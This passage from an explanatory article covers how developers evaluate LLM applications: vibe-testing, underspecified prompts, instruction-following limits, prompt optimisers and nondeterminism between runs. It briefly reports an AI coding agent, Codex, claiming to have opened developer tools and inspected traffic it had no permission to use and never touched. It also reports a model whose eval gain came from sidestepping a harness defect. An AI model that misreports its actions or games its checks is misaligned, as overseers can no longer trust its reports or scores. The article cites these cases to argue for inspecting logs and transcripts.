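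These figures suggest that between a quarter and a half of teams have some organised evaluation, far more than the repository tests alone would indicate. But a spreadsheet is a weaker safeguard than a test in the repository, which can run automatically whenever somebody changes a file. When the travel adviser's developer told it to stop asking questions, it also dropped the passport question. A spreadsheet of past requests would have helped only if she had remembered to rerun them all.

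### What people look for in an output

People judge model outputs on more than correctness. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical, about how they try out models on their own tasks. Of these, 82% said they did this kind of "vibe-testing". When asked how they judged the results, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% fit with their work. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from videos, forums, blogs and news sites. The reviewers commented on tone, how tiring an answer was to read, and whether the model took too much control away from them.

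These people were choosing between models, whereas a developer checks one prompt, but many of their criteria also apply to a travel plan. A developer would struggle to list them all before seeing some answers. Users may also disagree with the developer about what counts as a failure. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about people thinking aloud while they tried out a voice assistant. Sometimes the model did something only roughly related to the request, and the technical staff called it a bug, but the user said it had done just what they wanted. An exact rule written by the staff would have marked that response as an error.

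The requests a developer tries also affect what she concludes from reading the answers. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote standard programming problems to suit four imagined users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. Model graders then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. With the original wording, one of the models won 3% of the comparisons for the beginner. It won 77% with wording adapted to the beginner, but only 6% with a neutral rewrite. Because the graders were models and the tasks were short, the difference might be smaller with real users and longer work. Still, a developer who tests a travel-advice application only on trips she would take herself is not checking how well it serves other customers.

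### Why a score may not show what to fix

In van der Maden and colleagues' study, 17 of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap". One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to act on without knowing what caused it. Another measured groundedness, the extent to which the documents given to a model support its answer. When she asked her colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered.

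Verbal feedback can be just as hard to use. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising, which the team had not noticed. They agreed with her, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the tone, the persona, the length of the replies or the course of the conversation.

In ordinary software, a failed test usually points to a particular piece of code. But if 60% of the travel adviser's answers give correct visa advice, the rest could have failed for several reasons. The prompt may not ask for the advice clearly. The harness may have left out the customer's nationality or fetched an outdated page of entry rules. Or the model may have had everything it needed and made a mistake. Each problem needs a different fix, and the developer can't identify it from the score alone, so they have to read the failed answers together with the text the model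 received.

Some teams had found ways to make failures easier to trace. One participant tied every test to a written requirement, so that a failure showed what had gone wrong, if not why. van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. One participant said that when results arrived late in development, colleagues tended to launch anyway and promise to deal with the problems afterwards.

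An improved score can be misleading too. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer named Buleandra saw a newer model do so much better on an evaluation that he was about to report the result to the company's researchers. Then he read the transcripts and found that the model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

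### Is reading outputs enough?

Some developers think vibe checks are enough for most purposes. Olshansky, a software engineer writing when GPT-4 and Llama 3 were current, called them good enough and estimated that they made up 99% of evaluation in practice. That figure is a guess, and his main example is choosing a model for his own daily use, where he is judging output that he needs himself. He accepted that testing for regressions at scale requires more rigorous methods.

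A newer version of the argument is that Claude Code and other coding agents have succeeded without written evaluations. LangWatch's *Are evals dead?* reports this claim and replies that most people aren't building coding agents. LangWatch sells evaluation software, but its reply is good. A compiler and tests can check code within minutes, and two of the teams in the production interviews said they verified their agents' work this way. There is no comparable check for a holiday itinerary. Dai and colleagues also found that one coding agent, Google's Gemini CLI, does have evaluations in its repository, covering which tools the agent chooses, how it plans and how it uses memory.

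The developer and blogger Willison (2025) regards robust evaluation as the most important difference between well-engineered AI systems and those built in the hope that they will work. In *Stop "vibe testing" your LLMs. It's time for real evals*, which announced a Google product for running evaluations, Wiltberger (2025) argues that a developer who edits a prompt, runs it a few times and feels that it has improved cannot know whether it has. Both writers are experienced, but these are opinions, and neither post measures how many failures developers miss when they check outputs by inspection.

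Bug reports provide firmer evidence that readers can miss failures. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 255 bugs from two coding agents and two frameworks. These bugs appear only when the model replies in a particular way and the harness handles the reply badly. In 108 cases the agent seemed to run normally and gave a fluent but wrong answer with no error message. In one, OpenAI's Codex reported that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. Anybody who read only this answer would have approved it, but Codex had no permission to use those tools and the log contained no record of it doing so.

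The 108 cases are ones that users eventually noticed and reported, so the count excludes any that went unnoticed. They are a strong argument against reading only final answers, but a weaker argument against inspection in general, because reading the log exposed the false report. An automated check that scored only the final answer could also have missed it.

Companies with extensive evaluations also miss failures. According to the newsletter article *The Return of the Eval*, Anthropic found a fault in how it directed requests that, at its worst, had degraded 16% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4. The fault lasted for weeks because the company's evaluations did not measure what users were noticing.

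None of these studies compared similar products that differed only in how their developers checked them. The evidence for inspection therefore comes partly from products that have done well, though nobody knows how many of their failures went unnoticed. The argument against inspection is based on individual failures and on reasoning about how they happen.

Anthropic tells developers that teams get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition, but that this breaks down once an agent is in production and growing, often when users complain that it feels worse after a change. The travel adviser's developer reaches that point once she has customers and many earlier fixes to protect. If a new fault affects one answer in twenty, she will miss it about 86% of the time if she reads only three answers. If the fault is a missing visa reminder, she can miss it even in an answer she reads,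 because a well-written plan for a week in Beijing looks complete without one.

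## Requirements that the prompt does not state

The travel adviser's answer about a week in Beijing may include a paragraph on visas even though the prompt never mentions them. Guides to China often discuss visas, and a model trained on such guides tends to do the same. Because the answer is good, the developer sees no reason to add an instruction. But the visa paragraph came from a *default*, which is whatever the model does when the prompt doesn't specify what to do. The default may be different for a trip to Kenya, after an edit to the line about tone, or in the next model version.

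An underspecified prompt therefore looks fine as long as the defaults suit the requests the developer tries. Yang and colleagues give several reasons why she may not find out what is missing. Some requirements are conditional, such as warning about weather that could close a mountain road, and she will not think of that one if all her test trips are to cities. Some matter a great deal but the model rarely breaks them. For example, a travel adviser might suggest a dangerous activity once in several hundred answers. Others are hard to check by eye. A reader who doesn't know the city would not notice that two temples planned for the same morning are far apart.

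Running the same request several times doesn't reliably reveal missing requirements, because a model can give matching answers to an incomplete prompt. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on underspecified programming tasks. The models' solutions were on average 2.79 times as inconsistent as with the full descriptions, but on a large fraction of the tasks a model settled on one interpretation and kept to it.

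### How often models fill the gap

To measure how well defaults work, Yang and colleagues drew up 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. They took 21 from published prompts. The other 39 came from GPT-4o, which generated candidates either by listing what could go wrong or by criticising the outputs of smaller models. Human annotators kept the candidates they considered important enough.

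Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts, which let them compare results with the same requirement stated and unstated. They ran the prompts on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, with 100 test inputs per task. Each requirement had its own *validator*, an automated check by either a short program or a model grader with a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of the validators' verdicts and agreed with 95.6% on average.

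Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy, the share of outputs that met the requirement, by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share of cases reaching that level was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, and was 22.9% for conditional requirements. The conditional figure is too high because the validators passed any output to which the requirement didn't apply. For example, an adviser that never warned about the weather would pass on every trip where the weather was no problem.

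Models also met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without seeing them, and only three of those 21 requirements were conditional. Developers may be writing down what the model would do anyway and leaving out the special cases. That would fit the way they work, but this is weak evidence because the 21 requirements came from only three prompts.

Default behaviour was also less stable, so editing one part of a prompt can change behaviour that the prompt does not mention. When the researchers changed which other requirements a prompt stated, accuracy on an unstated requirement varied with a standard deviation of 8.9%, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When they excluded requirements that conflicted with one another, the contrast grew, with standard deviations of 0.8% for stated requirements and more than 7% for unstated ones.

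New model versions had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, and drops this large were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for product descriptions that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce them than the May version. The researchers attribute this to newer models getting better at following instructions, which protects stated requirements, while their default behaviour can shift in any direction.

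How much a developer can leave unstated depends heavily on the task. When the researchers added health advice and lesson planning, the share of unstated requirements that models almost always met was 25.1%, compared with 41.1% originally. The general pattern still held, and it also held on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model.

### Why not state everything?

Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them, so putting all 20 in the prompt does not ensure that they are all met. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models followed it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, average accuracy on them fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. At 85% per requirement, only about one answer in twenty would meet all 19 if misses were independent.

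Accuracy dropped by more than 5% for 37.5% of the requirements, and by 81.3% for GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples. Some requirements conflict. In about 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%, as when an explanation for people with almost no coding knowledge also had to describe error handling. Accuracy on other requirements fell without any obvious conflict, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

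"What Prompts Don't Say" calls stating every requirement an anti-pattern, which is a stronger claim than its results justify. Going from one stated requirement to 19 lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 14 points per requirement, while omitting a requirement lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average. A requirement that the model doesn't meet by default is therefore usually still worth stating. There is a better case for leaving out requirements the model meets anyway, since they take up room and may interfere with the others.

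### What has changed since 2024

Newer models can follow far longer lists of instructions, at least when the instructions are simple. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. Arize's May 2026 rerun, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, reproduced the earlier results on three of the old models and found newer models that included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000.

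Including a word is one of the easiest instructions to follow, because the model can always add another sentence. The score is also the share of required words included, rather than the share of reports that include all of them. A travel adviser that follows 19 of its 20 rules would score 95% on that measure, even if breaking the other rule leaves a customer without a visa.

Compliance rates are much lower when a test counts only answers that meet every rule than when it scores each rule separately. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 23.8% with 40 and none with 80. If the rules failed independently, 23.8% at 40 rules would correspond to about 96.5% compliance per rule.

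The limit is even lower for harder rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 constraints that code could check, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all of them less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Having the model plan first made no difference. Letting it correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints. Few applications need constraints like avoiding a letter, though, so the threshold of seven is a poor guide to how many rules a model could follow as a travel adviser.

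*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a travel adviser, with requirements on tone, persona and scope. The test includes only tasks on which a strong model had met every requirement at least once in eight attempts, so none was impossible. Across 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers met 90.6% of requirements. They met every requirement on 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but on only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20.

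Individual requirements were not much harder to meet in a long list. The share met stayed between 84% and 93% whatever the length, but a longer list gave more chances to miss one. If an answer had a 93% chance of meeting each of 17 independent requirements, it would meet all of them only about 29% of the time. Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent, but her generator discarded incompatible combinations of constraints, so her result can't rule out trouble from conflicts in real prompts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension between instructions was an important part of the decline as prompts got longer. A prompt that has grown by one fix after another probably suffers from both the number of requirements and the conflicts between them.

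It may help to tie each requirement to one part of the answer, for example by asking for visa advice in a section called "Before you go". In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), models drafted documents from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. GPT-5.5 scored an average of 0.96 out of 1. On documents without an outline, where every constraint applied to the whole text, it scored 0.71 and no model scored above 0.85. But GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, also scored 0.71 without an outline and only 0.59 with one, so GPT-5.5's higher score with an outline can't be explained by outlines making the task easier for every model. The two sets of tasks also had different numbers of constraints.

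Compliance in everyday work can be lower than in these tests. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions in coding agents' instruction files with the changes the agents then made to public projects. Mean compliance was 59.8%, and agents followed most instructions either always or never. A developer who checks the outputs can spot an instruction that never works in the first few outputs it applies to.

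### Searching for the requirements to state

Yang and colleagues propose letting a program decide which requirements go into the prompt. Write *rᵢ* = 1 if the prompt states requirement *i* and *rᵢ* = 0 if it doesn't. A prompt then corresponds to a string of *n* zeros and ones, *r* = (*r₁*, …, *rₙ*), and the program looks for

*r\** = arg max *f*(*r*), over all *r* in {0, 1}ⁿ,

where *f*(*r*) is the average accuracy on all the requirements, including those the prompt omits.

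Suppose the travel adviser has three requirements: a friendly tone, visa reminders and weather warnings. With all three stated, (1, 1, 1), accuracy might be 95%, 80% and 75%, an average of about 83%. With the line about tone removed, (0, 1, 1), the model might stay just as friendly and do better on the others, say 95%, 88% and 84%, for an average of 89%. The program would prefer the shorter prompt. (These figures are invented.)

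With 19 requirements there are 2¹⁹ selections, about 524,000, and scoring each one means running the application on many inputs. The researchers therefore use a standard method called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which works roughly as follows:

1. Build prompts from a few selections, run them on the training inputs and score the outputs with the validators.
2. Divide the selections into a better-scoring and a worse-scoring group, and estimate how often each group states each requirement.
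3. Try a new selection that resembles the better group more than the worse one, add its score to the record, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The experiment had a limit of nine prompts, tried on 30 training inputs per task. The researchers compared the search with three programs that rewrite the prompt's wording. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt without running it. COPRO, part of the open-source toolkit DSPy, has a model propose new versions and keeps those whose outputs score best. In this experiment, another model graded the outputs from 1 to 10. COPRO-R, the researchers' variant, uses the validators' results instead of that general grade. All of them started from prompts with 19 requirements and used Llama 3.3 70B.

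| Method | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Code explanation | Length of travel prompt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80.3% | 83.5% | 75.4% | 299 |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 79.8% | 84.5% | 77.4% | 1,233 |
| COPRO | 78.5% | 86.8% | 80.4% | 234 |
| COPRO-R | 81.1% | 91.3% | 84.2% | 281 |
| Search over requirements | 81.0% | 92.2% | 77.3% | 170 |

The search gained 3.8 points on average and COPRO-R gained 5.8. Most of the search's gain came from product descriptions. For travel advice it gained less than one point, well within the variation between prompts. The search shortened prompts more consistently, by over 40% on every task. COPRO-R's lead over plain COPRO may be partly due to spending. When both had the same budget of about five dollars per run on code explanation, COPRO came within 0.2% of COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long.

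The main drawback of the search is that it needs a validator for every requirement to calculate *f*(*r*). Somebody has to think of the requirement, write the check and confirm that it agrees with human judgement. A developer who has never thought about visas will have no validator for them, so the search will not add a visa reminder. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) likewise found that the losses from an underspecified prompt were hard to recover without the user's knowledge. It proposes generating guidelines on what a prompt for a given task should include. Users who followed them improved performance by between 15% and 82% on average, depending on the benchmark.

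The search also produces deliberately underspecified prompts. It drops requirements that the current model meets by default, and default behaviour tends to shift when the model changes. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend running the validators for all requirements, stated or not, after every change of prompt or model, and then choosing again which requirements to state. A developer who won't do this every time is probably safer leaving an important requirement in the prompt, even if it looks redundant today.

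### General prompt optimisers

Other optimisers need only an evaluation set and a score, and they search for wording that raises the score. Results on recent models are mixed. In *FLARE* (2026), an optimiser called GEPA raised GPT-5-Chat's score on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion, from about 34% to 45%, and the paper's own method reached 49%. Labelling emotions depends on conventions that a model can't easily guess, so a better prompt had plenty to add.

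Optimising a prompt may help little when the model already knows how to do the task. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) tested four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models and found no improvement. Three of five unconstrained runs ended with a worse prompt than they started with. A developer who did not compare the two prompts would have released the worse one. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried six optimisers on chess puzzles, and none raised GPT-5.6's average, although some helped a cheaper model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a great deal. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised for one benchmark often loses its advantage on another benchmark or a different model.

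An optimiser can also make a prompt worse at meeting requirements that its score leaves out. Han and Kim (*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, 2026) ran three optimisers on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, while valid citations, which the score did not include, fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points.

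This happened because the new prompts led the model to reason at length before giving its answer in the required format. The experiment cut every response off at 200 tokens, so between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses stopped before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those failures disappeared, and the remaining loss on unscored content requirements was under one point. Han and Kim's optimisers had mostly broken a rule about output format that a few lines of code could have checked.

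## Variation between runs, and what a few inspected outputs can show

Even when a prompt states every requirement, the application can answer the same request well in one run and badly in the next. The developer of the travel adviser sees part of this variation when she reads a few outputs, and simple probability shows how much she can conclude from them.

### Why the same request gets different answers

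Sampling is the most obvious cause. The model gives each candidate for the next token a score, *yᵢ*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. The formula, as given in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), is

*pᵢ* = exp(*yᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*yⱼ*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the plan starts in Beijing with probability 0.7, in Shanghai with 0.2 and in Xi'an with 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, Beijing's probability approaches 1.

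Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draw, because computers round numbers as they add them. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down at each step. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

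The order changes because a provider's server processes requests from many customers in batches. Thinking Machines found that the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so the rounding in one customer's answer depends on how busy the server is. The company also repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result each time. This counts against a common theory that the variation comes from parallel hardware, whose processor cores may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

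At temperature zero, a rounding difference changes the answer only when the two most likely tokens have almost equal probabilities. In 2025 the company gave a Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to *batch-invariant* arithmetic, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding above temperature zero had significant effects on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible effects on those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

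Some differences between runs are harmless, such as two correct versions of Feynman's birthplace, but an agent acts on its own text, so a small early difference can decide whether it succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real issues from software projects for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In two runs of one task at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

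### How much answers vary

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) reported that setting the temperature to zero did not make ChatGPT's programs fully repeatable. It does reduce variation in some models. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the number of distinct outputs from GPT-4o mini was about 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero and 99% at 0.7.

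Developers often can't set the temperature of current models to zero. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Eight rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a request to GPT-5.5 with an unsupported temperature of 1.5. OpenAI's own interface rejects such a request, but the intermediary OpenRouter returned a normal answer. A developer can therefore set a temperature without realising that it has no effect.

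Suzuki sent each deployment 70 prompts, five times on each of two days. Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one sentence of regulatory guidance. The model had to label the guidance "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine", and quote its evidence. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their label on at least one prompt. One prompt was about whether a study had used at least two meters and taken ten measurements per glucose level with each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" in one run, "not satisfied" in another, and "cannot determine" in the other three.

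The cited evidence varied more than the labels. Through Anthropic's own service, Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 prompts within a day but cited different passages on 23. The service mattered for one older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose full output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic and on two through Amazon. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels differed between the days, so a developer who tested it on a single day would have thought it stable. Suzuki's company has an interest in the result because it built a pipeline designed to give repeatable answers, but others could repeat the test of commercial services, which was simple and cost about $1,300.

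Results vary much less on some tasks. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted information from datasheets and passed all 25 checks in every repeat. A third model gave consistent verdicts on only 13 of the 25, mostly because of a fault in the software serving it. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved moderately on structured customer-service tasks but barely on open-ended web-browsing tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary because they have more ways to attempt a task.

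### What a few good outputs can show

If the travel adviser fails on 5% of its answers, a developer who reads ten independent answers has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no failure.

She can also work backwards from a clean sample. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

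If all *n* inspected outputs are good, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which *n* good answers in a row would occur one time in twenty. At any higher failure rate, they would occur less often than that. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the sample can't show that.

| Good answers read, with no failure | Chance of this if 5% of answers fail | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
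|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 50 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

Ruling out a failure rate of 5% takes 59 good answers with no failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. By the same calculation, five identical runs in Suzuki's experiment rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run. A deployment may therefore be unstable on a prompt even if its labels never changed in those runs.

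The bound assumes that the answers are independent, the requests are representative of what users will send, and the reader recognises every failure. If she notices only half the failures, ten apparently good answers limit the rate of failures she would notice to 26%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 52%.

Running the China request 100 times would tell the developer a lot about that request and nothing about a weekend in Rome. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* randomly chosen requests and *N* runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

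(*τ*² + *v*/*N*) / *M*,

where *τ*² is the variance of the true success rates across requests and *v* is the average variance of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the developer can collect 100 answers from each of the two imaginary advisers, which are both 90% accurate. Adviser A always fails on a tenth of requests, so *τ*² is 0.09 and *v* is 0. Running ten requests ten times each gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, while running 100 different requests once each gives 3 points. Adviser B has a 10% chance of failing on every request, so both plans give 3 points. Using different requests is therefore the better way to estimate the overall rate from a fixed number of answers, but only repeated runs can show whether an adviser behaves like A or like B. Extra attempts also can't correct an unrepresentative mix of requests, as Milletarì and Kundu point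 out.

Revising the prompt on the same examples breaks these assumptions, even if the examples were initially representative. Suppose 30% of answers are bad and the developer's edits don't change that. A round of three answers will still be all good about 34% of the time. If she keeps editing and rerunning until she sees three good answers, she has an 88% chance of seeing them within five rounds, even though the prompt is no better. The bound doesn't apply to that last set of answers because she would have kept editing if it had contained a failure.

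A developer who edits a prompt with three particular requests in mind may improve the answers to those requests without improving the answers to anyone else's. To get a valid bound on the failure rate, she has to stop editing and then run requests that played no part in the revisions. If she finds a failure and edits the prompt again, she needs new requests for the next check.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

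Researchers who run a task several times report *pass@k* (the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds) and *pass^k* (the chance that all *k* succeed). If each independent run has a 90% chance of success, at least one of eight runs will almost certainly succeed, but all eight will succeed only 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

The first measure suits a user who can recognise a correct result, such as a programmer who runs a coding agent five times and keeps a version that passes the tests. A traveller asking about visas usually gets one answer and can't tell if it is right. The success rate of a single run matters most to her. The second measure shows whether the next traveller with the same question will get an equally good answer.

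*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates both with an agent that has a 70% chance of rebooking a flight. Over three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. This calculation is correct for one task with a fixed success rate, but it can be badly wrong when the rate is an average over many tasks. It works for adviser B but not for adviser A, whose failures all occur on the same requests.

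Real agents fall between A and B. The table compares measured results with what the simple formula predicts from the average alone. The Devstral-2 figures come from Bjarnason and colleagues. The others come from *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks chosen because current models found them hard. Success here means full credit.

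| Agent | Average run | At least one of five: measured | Formula | All five: measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 47% | 78.7% | 9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 36% | 73.6% | 15% | 0.1% |

The formula overstates how often the agents eventually succeed and understates how often they succeed every time. The correct method estimates each task separately. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. This is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 3, the estimate is 56/120, or 47%. Averaging the estimates over all tasks gives pass^*k*.

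Models with similar average success rates can differ considerably in how consistently they succeed. Opus 5.5 had more tasks that it fully solved at least once than GPT-6 Astra did, but fewer that it fully solved every time. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergency procedures, two models succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks and the other on 43%. Across all models in that test, 31% of model-task pairs had both successes and failures in three runs. On one type of ambiguous task in *AM-Bench* (2026), two models each succeeded at least once in three runs on 49% of tasks, but one succeeded in all three on 25.5% and the other on 31.3%.

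A stable total score can hide large variation between runs on individual tasks. Of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score but the largest variation between runs of the same task. Its good and bad runs averaged out over 100 tasks, but a user with one task would still have noticed the variation.

### Errors over many steps

Multiplying the success rates of an application's steps, which gave 82% for ten steps at 98% each, is exactly right if 98% is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. If 98% is only each step's overall success rate, the share of error-free runs depends on how the failures are spread. It is 98% if the same runs fail at every step, and 80% if no run fails at more than one step, because the ten 2% failure rates then add up to 20%. For fifty steps the range widens to 0–98%, so the 36%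 that multiplication gives could be far off.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If the travel adviser's weather lookup fails and the model tries again, the plan may be just as good. When this happens, multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimates the success rate of the whole run. Vrdoljak and colleagues found only weak correlations between a run's length and its score, ranging from −0.15 to +0.17 depending on the model, whereas longer runs would fail more often if every step carried the same independent risk of ruining the task. Longer runs may include more checking, which would offset some of the risk.

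Many omissions seem to happen by chance rather than because the model can't do the step. When a model left out a required step in a failed *AeroCopilotBench* run, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two attempts in 44% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who inspects only one run can't tell whether the model skipped the step by chance or never performs it.

### Reducing the variation

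Running each stored request several times shows the developer which requests give varying results, though it does not reduce the variation. Five runs of forty requests cost as much as one run of 200 different requests. Total scores vary between runs even on large tests. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated a 500-task benchmark ten times for each agent and setting, the best and worst totals differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Comparing two prompts therefore requires statistical analysis as well as their scores.

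Clearer instructions can make an agent more consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. One using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of tasks, and in all ten runs on about 36%. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, the share of tasks that the agent completed in three out of three runs rose from 45% to 58%. They took the missing criteria from the scoring program, which a developer doesn't have, so her own rewriting would probably help less.

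Fixed inference settings can make outputs identical, but mainly for developers who run an open model on their own server. With batch-invariant arithmetic, none of Suzuki's 700 outputs from one open model varied between runs. With it switched off and eight requests arriving at once, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts. Batch-invariant arithmetic took 18% longer, and in a test by Thinking Machines it raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds. The hardware also has to stay the same, because switching to a different model of graphics chip changed 34 of 776 labels in Suzuki's pipeline.

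Removing randomness can make results worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with batch-invariant arithmetic on three small open models. Two of the models then succeeded in all three runs on more tasks, one did so on fewer, and none became fully consistent.

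Voting keeps the randomness but runs the same request several times and takes the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency*. If each run answers a yes-or-no question about visas correctly 90% of the time, independently, the majority of three runs is correct 97% of the time and the majority of five 99%. The developer pays for three or five runs instead of one. Voting doesn't help with requests that the model usually gets wrong. If each run is correct 40% of the time, the majority of three is correct only 35% of the time. Voting would improve adviser B but do nothing for adviser A's double-entry trips. It also needs answers that code can match, so it could decide whether a traveller needs a visa but not which of three itineraries to send.

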